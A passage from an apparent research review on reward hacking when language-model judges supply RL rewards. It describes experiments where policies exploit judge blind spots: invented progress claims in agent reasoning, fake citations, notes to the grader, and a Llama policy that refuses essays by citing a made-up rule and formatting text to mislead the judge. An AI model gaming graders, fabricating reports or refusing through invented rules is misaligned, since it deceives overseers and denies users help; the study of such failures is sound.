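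A comparison of two Qwen models suggests that a blind spot can shrink without more reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its thinking mode off, accepted one non-answer on 84.7% of problems. The newer Qwen3.8-27B, tested with the same prompt and settings, accepted each of the 14 non-answers on at most 1.5% of problems. At that rate, even the most common planted flaws would have had an exposure below 0.17, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B.

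It is uncertain how far these results carry over to larger policies and open-ended tasks. In the three control runs, which had no planted flaws, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. But a larger policy might find exploits outside the 14 known kinds, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a flaw they have not thought of. The tasks also had short answers with a known reference. When a judge grades essays, the exploit is more likely to be a persuasive paragraph than an empty reply, and those are much harder to count.

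### The case that an imperfect judge is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that reinforcement learning tolerates a surprising amount of error in its rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs, with unit tests as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the rewards. With a chosen probability p, they swapped passes and failures in every test result for a whole group of answers.

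Near the end of training, the policy's average score was 0.890 out of 1 with correct rewards, 0.884 when p was 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. Given the variation between runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 percentage points, which is still small for a reward that is reversed a fifth of the time.

The mathematics of GRPO explains much of this. Reversing a group's rewards turns its vector of advantages A into −A, so the average training signal is

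(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. At 50%, it disappears, apart from a small formatting penalty that Plesner and colleagues left unchanged. Reversing each answer's results separately did more harm than reversing the whole group's together. At 10%, the policy's best score was 0.864 with separate reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 with correct rewards.

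These errors were random. Each time a problem came up in training, a new draw decided whether to reverse the results, regardless of what the policy had written, so no kind of bad answer reliably earned reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also models errors as random, with set false-positive and false-negative rates, and corrects the training for them. The blind spots that sceptics describe are errors that depend on the content of the answer and recur whenever that content does. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model such errors.

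They also tried two language models as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct test results they saw, but more of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differ in more than their error rates. The comparison still gives some support to both sides, because a real judge with ordinary flaws trained a good policy and a weaker one produced what looks like reward hacking.

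### The same error rate, different outcomes

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers, where software can check every answer exactly, and built specific errors into the checker. Under random errors, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant during training. Under systematic errors, which depend on the problem and the answer, the rates change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

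Random errors mostly slowed learning, as Plesner and colleagues had found. Wrongly rejecting good answers was also fairly harmless, even when the errors were systematic, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled below the level reached with correct rewards. When the checker accepted any answer that opened with a certain polite word, the policy added the word, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and also stalled. When the word was instead one associated with programming, the policy began to write imitation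 code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the answers that contained each trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. If C(t) is positive, answers with the trigger are better than average, and rewarding them tends to stall learning rather than destroy it. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is common at the start, the policy collapses. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) usually died out before doing harm. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the damage depended on what the policy already tended to write.

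A judge with a lower error rate can still train a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new checker made strictly fewer errors, but the policies trained with it did worse, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction.

### Overrating and underrating

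Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, offer a way to predict some of this damage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Because the rules were code, the researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request had caused the decision and score every explanation correctly. They used flawed versions of this score as the training reward. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

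| Reward used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 |
| Exact score | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Exact score with one access rule missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Language model judge | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.71 |
| Checks whether true causes are present, ignores extra ones | 0.69 |
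| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The flawed rewards in the last two rows never penalized an explanation for citing irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In the first run in the last row, the flawed score reached 0.94 on new tasks while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The missing access rule made many scores wrong but did little harm, because better explanations still mostly scored higher than worse ones.

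Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each reward preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. At the same rate of wrong preferences reaching the policy, rewards that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. They also did more damage in a second implementation, but the total damage was much smaller, and none of the causes the researchers tested accounted for that difference.

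Random errors at a 15% rate did about as much damage here as the rewards that the model had learned to exploit. But this rate applied to each of ten features separately, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one error.

The language model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm in its single run. It had to identify which features an explanation cited, and it preferred the worse explanation in only 9% of pairs. Like the 30-billion-parameter judge of Plesner and colleagues, it shows that a judge can be imperfect without having a blind spot that the policy finds.

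### Why the reward cannot reveal the blind spot

Reward normally rises during successful training, so a rising reward is no warning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it can hide a decline. They considered a fixed judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts and h the share of those that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − h). If p rises from 50% to 70% while h rises from 10% to 40%, reward goes up by 20 percentage points but correctness falls from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises if

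p × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of p)

When a judge accepts wrong answers, training can make them more common, and the larger their share of the rewarded answers, the more they contribute to each update. Learning to be correct can also make them more common, if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. It can also make them rarer, so a judge's errors do not always make the model worse.

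Moya and colleagues also proved that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether a judge has accepted any errors. The same judge and policy could produce identical records in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Because the judge gives the same verdicts in both, collecting more of them doesn't help distinguish the two. A judge with a larger thinking budget can give different verdicts, which could expose some errors, but its own record has the same limitation.

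They conclude that training needs some information about correctness from outside the judge, such as audits that give the true label for a sample of accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was mostly enough when learning would otherwise have stalled, but they had to use it every other step when the policy would otherwise have collapsed.

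## Whether a larger thinking budget protects a judge from text written to sway it

A judge might be less easily swayed by text written to win its approval if it had longer to think. The cleanest test is to show the same judge the same bad work with and without such text, at different thinking budgets. These tests involve no policy training, but they isolate the effect of the budget better than a training run can.

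More thinking tends to help somewhat when the judge can check a claim against evidence in front of it or only has to ignore something irrelevant, but very little when the claim depends on a fact the judge does not have.

### Misleading accounts of an agent's work

The most direct test of the thinking budget is in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They studied judges of web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a browser. The judge sees a screenshot, the agent's action and the agent's stated reasoning for each step of a run, then decides whether the run succeeded.

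A pilot with 50 tasks compared two versions of the same agent, one told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two versions succeeded about equally often, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident version's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively.

Telling an agent to sound confident can also change what it does, so the main experiment kept the agent's behaviour fixed. The researchers took 800 recorded runs and had a language model rewrite only the stated reasoning, keeping every action and screenshot. Some rewrites changed only the style, to make the agent sound more competent or more careful. Others added false content, such as progress that never happened, invented faults in the website, or a new reading of the task that the agent's actions would satisfy. In one run the agent clicked the wrong check-in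 date, and the language model added a false claim that the agent had selected the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, had correctly failed the original run but passed the rewritten version, even though the record of the click still showed the mistake.

The main measure is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate, which here is the share of failed runs that it accepts as successes:

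absolute rise = rate with rewritten reasoning − rate with original reasoning

relative rise = absolute rise / rate with original reasoning

When the rewriting invented progress, GPT-4o's rate of accepting failed runs rose by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to about 56%. Suppose that GPT-4o accepts 80% of successful runs, that the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and that a run earns a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 if not. Inventing progress in its failed runs would then raise the agent's average reward from 0.44 to 0.63. To earn as much without inventing progress, the agent would have to raise its success rate to about 68%.

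Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, were less affected by invented progress, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose by about 7.5 percentage points. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also reasons before it answers, accepted more than half of the failed runs. Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs differed widely in how much the rewriting swayed them, so that accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a judge would hold up.

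### What larger budgets and more votes changed

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 increasingly large thinking budgets. Rewriting that only made the agent sound more competent raised false positives by 23% at 1,000 tokens, but by 12% at 4,000 to 8,000. Rewriting that invented progress raised them by about 36% at 1,000 tokens and 22% at 8,000. Budgets above 8,000 tokens brought smaller or inconsistent gains.

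These percentages are almost certainly relative rises, not percentage points, although the paper does not label them. The same results put GPT-4o's rise under invented progress at nearly 93%, which matches its relative rise. It cannot be a rise in percentage points, because GPT-4o already accepted 29% of failed runs and could add at most 71 points.

The benefit looks much smaller in absolute terms. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 16% of failed runs when it saw the original reasoning. If that rate was the same in thinking mode, increasing the thinking budget eightfold lowered its acceptance of failed runs with invented progress from roughly 21% to 19%. That drop of about two percentage points removes about 40% of the manipulation's effect.

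A warning in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning did at least as much. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's absolute rise from 7.5 points to 3, a cut of 60%, without increasing the budget. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for hidden instructions, that longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if it has one. The warning cut the rise by a smaller proportion for weaker judges. GPT-4o's rise fell from 27 points to 18, and that of Pixtral-12B, a smaller open model, fell only from 36 to 32.

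Voting helped modestly, about as much as thinking did. Increasing the number of sampled judgments from 4 to 32 reduced GPT-4o's relative rise from 23% to 15% and Pixtral's from 46% to 37% when the agent merely sounded competent. When the agent invented progress, GPT-4o's relative rise fell only from 93% to 84%.

Voting did little to counter invented claims of progress, which suggests that the claims fooled GPT-4o on the same runs nearly every time. They reversed about 42% of its correct failure verdicts. If every run it had correctly judged a failure had a 42% chance of passing on each reading, a majority vote over 32 readings would have passed fewer than one in five of them. Voting reduced the error far less than that, so most of the error must have been a bias that the votes shared.

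The researchers also replaced the screenshots with written captions, to check whether GPT-4o was just bad at reading images. Invented progress still raised its false-positive rate by 17.5 points. Among the mistakes, they found judges that accepted a claim of success without comparing it with the recorded actions, or that mistook a thorough effort for a finished task. These judges had the evidence they needed but did not use it. More thinking corrected less than half of this problem, even though it is the kind that more thinking should correct.

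### Text that the judge only has to ignore

Thinking helps most when the persuasive text has no bearing on the answer's quality. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, by about 10 points on RewardBench and used less than twice the compute. The researchers then measured how often that judge changed its verdict when something other than the answers' quality changed.

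| What changed in the comparison | Verdicts that changed, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Claim about which model or person wrote an answer | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Claim about the writer's demographic group | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Irrelevant story about the writer | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 26.1% | 16.5% |

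With thinking, the judge changed fewer verdicts in every row, and in most rows the reduction was between a third and a half. The irrelevant story serves as a baseline because a judge that samples its text randomly will change some verdicts whatever the prompt contains. Without thinking, the share of verdicts changed by the claim about popular opinion was only 2.7 points higher than the share changed by the story. With thinking, it was 2.0 points higher. Much of the improvement may therefore be general steadiness rather than resistance to that claim. However, the story was mildly flattering, so it is not a perfectly neutral comparison.

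The gains also came mostly from problems the judge could solve. When a comparison included a claim about who wrote an answer, thinking raised the share of verdicts the judge kept from 86.5% to 96.6% on reasoning problems, but lowered it from 85.7% to 83.7% on difficult chat questions. A judge can rely less on other cues when it has solved the problem itself, but a chat question may not have a solution to find.

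On safety questions, a detailed rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's larger gain to its explicit criteria for a correct refusal. They tested resistance to these biases only on the 4-billion-parameter model, so their results may not hold for much stronger judges.

Thinking has much less room to improve current frontier judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four generative judges on several kinds of manipulation: Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, and GPT-5.6 with and without thinking. The two GPT-5.6 judges offer the fairest comparison because they are the same model. The first three rows below give the share of correct verdicts that the manipulation reversed, and the rest give the share of all verdicts that changed.

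| Manipulation | GPT-5.6, thinking off | GPT-5.6, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the grader that the wrong answer is verified | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Fake system message favouring the wrong answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer claims to have checked itself | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse answer made longer | 3% | 3% |
| Worse answer rewritten in a cheerful tone | 2% | 2% |
| Worse answer cites a made-up book | 33% | 29% |
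| Worse answer cites a made-up web page | 32% | 30% |
| Better answer rewritten in an angry tone | 91% | 86% |
| Better answer rewritten in a fearful tone | 82% | 78% |
| Better answer rewritten in a sad tone | 79% | 69% |

GPT-5.6 almost always ignored text addressed to the grader, with or without thinking. Every judge had an instruction to disregard claims about grading inside the answers, and the frontier models followed it. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answer contained a note to the grader, so it probably counted the note against the answer. A policy that added such notes would lose reward under a judge like this.

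Subramanian mainly studied decision models, which choose between given options in a single pass and write no text. The same note reversed none of the correct verdicts from DReX-Max, the most resistant of these models, and 49% of those from Mercury-Decide, the least resistant. Neither model can reason before it answers, so something else must explain the difference. Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative judge, did worse than any of them with thinking off: the note reversed 77% of its correct verdicts. Subramanian did not report the figure with thinking on, which would have shown whether reasoning can protect a weak judge.

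### Claims that need outside facts

Made-up citations changed about 30% of verdicts for each of the four generative judges, two of which used thinking. Opus 5.5 changed 31% of its verdicts when the worse answer cited a made-up book and 27% when it cited a made-up web page, nearly the same as Haiku's 31% and 28%. Thinking lowered GPT-5.6's rate by four points for books and two for web pages, but differences that small could easily be chance with only 150 comparisons of each kind.

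More than half of the verdicts that GPT-5.6 with thinking and Opus changed must have moved to the answer with the made-up source, though some may have moved the other way. The two models had at first preferred the better answer in 86% and 89% of the pairs, so relatively few of their verdicts could have moved towards it.

A judge cannot work out by reasoning alone that a cited book does not exist, unless it knows the literature well. It can reason that the citation might be false, but it has the same reason to doubt a genuine one. If it cannot look sources up, it has to credit both or neither. Crediting neither would stop the exploit but also remove the reward for citing real evidence. The rubric ruled out rewards for length, formatting or a confident tone, but it had no rule for citations.

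Made-up books and web pages also swayed the decision models, changing between 17% and 28% of verdicts in the five whose results Subramanian reported. These models were about as steady as the generative judges, or steadier, so the ability to reason at length did not remove judges' tendency to trust citations.

Giving the judge outside information can help much more. On one benchmark, the decision model Jev was 12.9 points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. When Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem once and asked Jev only whether an answer agreed with that solution, the difference shrank to 0.1 points. For Kev-4B, a smaller decision model, the difference went from 26 points to a slight one in the opposite direction.

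Writing a reference still takes extra compute, but it establishes the facts before the judge sees any persuasive text. The same reference can also be used to grade every answer to a problem. In a test with 16 answers to each problem, writing one reference and having Jev grade all 16 answers against it cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 think about each answer. The two methods chose a correct answer about equally often, in 90.8% and 91.2% of cases respectively. GRPO would allow the same saving because it also samples a group of answers to each problem.

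References work only when a question has a single right answer. On requests with exact formatting or wording constraints, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 50% with a checklist to 28% with a reference. When developers give a judge a task because no simple rule can check it, the task is usually closer to these requests than to a mathematics problem.

### When the standard itself moves

The better answer lost most of its wins when it was rewritten in an angry tone, even with the judge thinking. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus check whether the rewriting had altered the substance of the answers, and dropping the doubtful cases hardly changed the results. A judge needs no outside facts to compare an angry answer with a calm one, since both are on the page, so these results do not fit a simple division between what a judge can and cannot check.

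One explanation is that the judges were applying a standard the rubric never ruled out. The rubric put correctness first, then following instructions, then helpfulness, and a person might well find an angry answer less helpful. More thinking does not settle how much tone should count. For reward hacking, the bias is less alarming than its size suggests, because it mostly hurt good answers written in an unpleasant tone, and a cheerful tone barely helped worse answers.

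A judge's own instructions can also shift its standard. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a persona in the system prompt, such as a strict or a lenient examiner, and measured the effect on their accuracy. The judges compared answers with a reference, using either 10 tokens or up to 8,192. The sensitivity columns give the difference in percentage points between a judge's best and worst accuracy across six personas, and the last two columns give the change caused by the lenient persona alone.

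| Judge | Sensitivity, 10 tokens | Sensitivity, 8,192 tokens | Lenient persona, 10 tokens | Lenient persona, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.49 | 6.15 | −10.20 | −2.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 | +2.15 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.55 | 1.36 | −0.22 | −1.27 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.06 | 11.74 | −1.29 | −1.10 |

Longer reasoning made three of the five judges more sensitive and two less so. Phi-4-mini changed the most, becoming eleven times as sensitive. Laddha and colleagues suggest that each extra reasoning token lets the persona influence the chain of thought further, especially in a weaker judge. But Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge in the table when no persona was used, became less sensitive, so weakness alone does not explain the pattern.

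The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy the most, from 87.6% to 75.7%, by leading it to doubt correct answers. A safety-minded persona had the next largest effect, lowering it to 83.6%. The lenient persona matters more for gaming because it encourages a judge to accept wrong answers. With more reasoning, the lenient persona harmed Llama much less and Phi-4 slightly more. The number of tokens may not be the only cause, because the short-budget prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the long-budget prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

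A policy cannot write its judge's system prompt, so it could not exploit these personas directly. But they show that a longer chain of thought can increase the effect of a mistaken standard. A policy would need to shift the judge's standard through its answer, for instance by suggesting how strictly to interpret the question. The task reinterpretations in *Gaming the Judge* attempt this, although the researchers did not test them on judges with larger thinking budgets.

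### Whether a judge should read the policy's reasoning

Showing the judge only an agent's actions, and not its reasoning, entirely prevents manipulation through the reasoning but also removes useful information. In *Gaming the Judge*, most judges recognized a smaller share of successful runs when the agent's honest, unaltered reasoning was hidden. For o4-mini, the share fell by about 13 points. The researchers thought a series of clicks was harder to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

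Warnings had a similar drawback. Across the judges, hiding the reasoning or adding a strong warning about manipulation cut the share of reversed verdicts by up to 30–40%, but the share of real successes that judges missed also rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that these remedies mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real progress from false claims.

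Wrongly rejecting good answers is easier to accept in training than in evaluation. A benchmark that misses successes gives a wrong score. Egashira and colleagues found that in training, wrong rejections did little lasting harm, while systematically accepting bad answers did a lot. On hard tasks, though, wrong rejections increase the advantage of any exploit that remains.

OpenAI (2026) reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A general argument for this rule is that a reward based partly on the reasoning favours reasoning that the judge scores highly, whether or not it is true. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited in *Gaming the Judge*, found that models can learn to hide misbehaviour when trained against a monitor that reads their chain of thought. Developers who want to check the reasoning for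 signs of cheating therefore have a second reason to keep it out of the reward.

Hiding the chain of thought does not protect the judge from persuasion in the answer. An agent can still repeat a false claim of success in its final message. The judge can compare that claim with the agent's actions and screenshots, but it has no such record for an essay or advice.

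## What happened when policies were trained against reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University trained policies on open-ended tasks, such as writing essays, against either answer-only or reasoning judges. They tracked how a more trusted judge scored the outputs. Those scores kept rising for policies trained against the better reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that at least one of these policies had learned to fool the trusted judge.

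### The design

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, set to high reasoning effort. It read a user's request and an answer, reasoned, and scored the answer from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues used its judgments to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family.

The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were trained to give the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They were first distilled on the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward based on how their scores compared with the gold judge's.

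Each trained judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to test requests, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Preliminary runs had produced answers written to manipulate the judge, so the researchers told every judge to look for such text and treat any answer containing it as very poor. This gave the judges an explicit rule, and Wu and colleagues argued that longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has been given.

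### Answer-only judges of every size

All the policies trained against answer-only judges ended up severely hacking the reward. Most eventually earned the full 9 points from their training judge, while their gold scores rose for a while and then fell. Gold scores fell with all four sizes of judge, but with larger judges they peaked higher and started to fall later, as the curves from 2022 would predict for a judge with a smaller coefficient b.

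Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to its starting point by penalizing KL divergence. They tested four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a Llama policy trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy hacked the reward at every strength. Gao and colleagues had found no measurable gain in gold score from such a penalty.

### Reasoning judges and the effect of effort

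With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the training reward again climbed almost to the maximum, but this time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still lost gold score after peaking, but they peaked higher and declined less than those trained against the answer-only judge of the same size.

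The late acceleration is suspicious. Liu, Yu and colleagues thought the policies had probably discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration. A run stopped at step 600 would have shown only modest, steady improvement.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each setting. The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

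| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per judgment | Agreement with the gold judge | Training examples | What happened to the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 125,000 | Reached a high training reward sooner than with medium effort, with more severe hacking by the gold score |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 165,000 | Higher gold scores than with low effort, especially for Qwen2.5, but lower on average than with high effort |
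| High | 982 | 89.3 | 164,000 | Gold scores kept rising and ended highest |

This is the clearest sign in the study that the amount of reasoning matters, since the judges all started from the same model. But it does not show the effect of raising one judge's thinking budget, because each judge had learned from reasoning of a different length. The training examples also differed, because the researchers kept only those on which the gold judge reached the same decision as at high effort. This left the low-effort judge with about a quarter fewer examples, and probably easier ones, since the gold judge had needed little reasoning to reach the same decision.

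### What the high scores meant

Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced after step 1,100. The policy had largely stopped helping users. In the published example, a user asks for a short essay on personal habits. The policy declines, cites an invented rule against writing essays, and praises its refusal as correct. It also arranges some of this text so that a judge may mistake it for something other than the answer under review. The policy used this strategy consistently across the outputs they read.

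The gold judge gave that refusal 9 out of 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was therefore right, and noted that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The judge had applied its instructions sensibly to a false premise. A longer chain of thought does little to prevent this kind of error if every step assumes the premise is true.

The gold judge still failed to detect the strategy after the researchers rewrote its instructions. They changed the format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at this pattern, some of them in the higher-priority instructions that OpenAI trains gpt-oss to follow over text in its input. Subramanian's frontier judges, by contrast, almost always ignored notes addressed to the grader. Those notes were fixed in advance, whereas this policy had learned over about a thousand training steps to write text that influenced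 a judge.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 with one from a baseline model. The benchmark's user requests and judge instructions differ from those used in training, where the judge scored one answer at a time.

A second Llama policy did even better there. Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained it against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, so a group of eight required 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. Training took about six times as long, which ruled out larger experiments. The table shows both policies' scores next to those of well-known models, after the benchmark's statistical correction for style.

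| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

Without the style correction, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to invent requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark the other answer down for not meeting them.

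On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own answer before judging the two it was comparing. Subramanian found that a solution written in advance removed almost all of one decision model's preference for elaborate wrong answers. Writing an answer first may have helped less here because the policy made the question appear to have extra requirements, and a judge cannot tell from an answer to the original question whether those requirements are genuine.

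The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored much lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policies, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. The published examples all come from Llama policies, so the rise in the Qwen policies' gold scores may reflect more real improvement. Both fooled judges date from 2025, and stronger current judges might not accept the same outputs.

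### Why both camps can cite the study

Some of the evidence favours longer reasoning. By the gold score, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned remained reliable when policies were trained against it, while an answer-only judge more than three times its size did not. Results also improved with each increase in reasoning effort from low to high. The gold judge, which reasons at length, detected the decline in every policy that had hacked an answer-only judge. So a large reasoning model can reject a lot of text that gets full marks from a small answer-only model.

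Sceptics can answer that the gold judge was the strongest reasoner in the experiment and had instructions to look for manipulation, yet still gave full marks to a useless refusal. The policy had trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, not the gold judge, but what it learned also worked on the gold judge, which had about 30 times as many. One would expect this if what gets exploited depends on a blind spot the judges share.

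The two readings are compatible because they concern different exploits. Reasoning seems to have blocked the exploits that work on judges that answer immediately, but training then continued until the policy found one that works on judges that reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in training rewards, summarizes the result by saying that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge".

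For a developer, this may be the worse of the two failures. When a policy hacks an answer-only judge, the gold score falls, so the developer can stop training and go back to an earlier version. But when the Llama policy was trained against a reasoning judge, its training score, gold score and score on an independent benchmark all improved, and only reading the outputs revealed the problem.

### Reasoning traces, rubrics and agreement

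In one test of where the reasoning judges' apparent strength came from, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation. These judges still reasoned before giving a score and learned from the gold judge's scores, but they never saw its reasoning. Policies hacked them in the same way they hacked the answer-only judges.

In another test, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge used these rubrics in its own training and when grading the policies. The policies hacked that judge too. The researchers also tried the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training. The scores it gave rose quickly during policy training, but the policies improved only slightly by the gold judge's standard.

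The table compares the trained judges by their agreement with the gold judge before any policy had optimized against them.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
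| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two successful judges were both trained on the gold judge's own reasoning. Agreement does not explain the outcome, since the judge with the highest agreement failed, while the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge succeeded with lower agreement than three of the four that failed.

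Liu, Yu and colleagues concluded that access to this reasoning was essential, and suggested that it provides finer supervision than scores alone. A judge that has to reproduce the steps of a judgment learns why an answer deserves its score. The argument for R-Align, which rewarded judges for giving the right reasons, is similar.

Another possible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b also learns its mistakes. If the training judge learns to accept rules that an answer cites, a policy that exploits this habit will also score well with the gold judge. A policy trained against a judge without distillation exploits that judge's own blind spots, which the gold judge detects. In that case, distillation would make the two judges more alike without necessarily making the training judge harder to game.

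The gold score would rise under either explanation, so the rise alone can't show which is right. The Llama policy's outputs support the second explanation, at least for the late stage of training. The first may still apply to the slower rise before that stage.

Related experiments also give reason to doubt that more written analysis always makes a better reward. Raychev and colleagues usually found the opposite ranking of reasoning and answer-only judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that graded answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Policies trained against judges that gave the verdict before the critique had the best or joint-best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, compared with three for judges that wrote the critique first and three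 for judges that wrote no critique.

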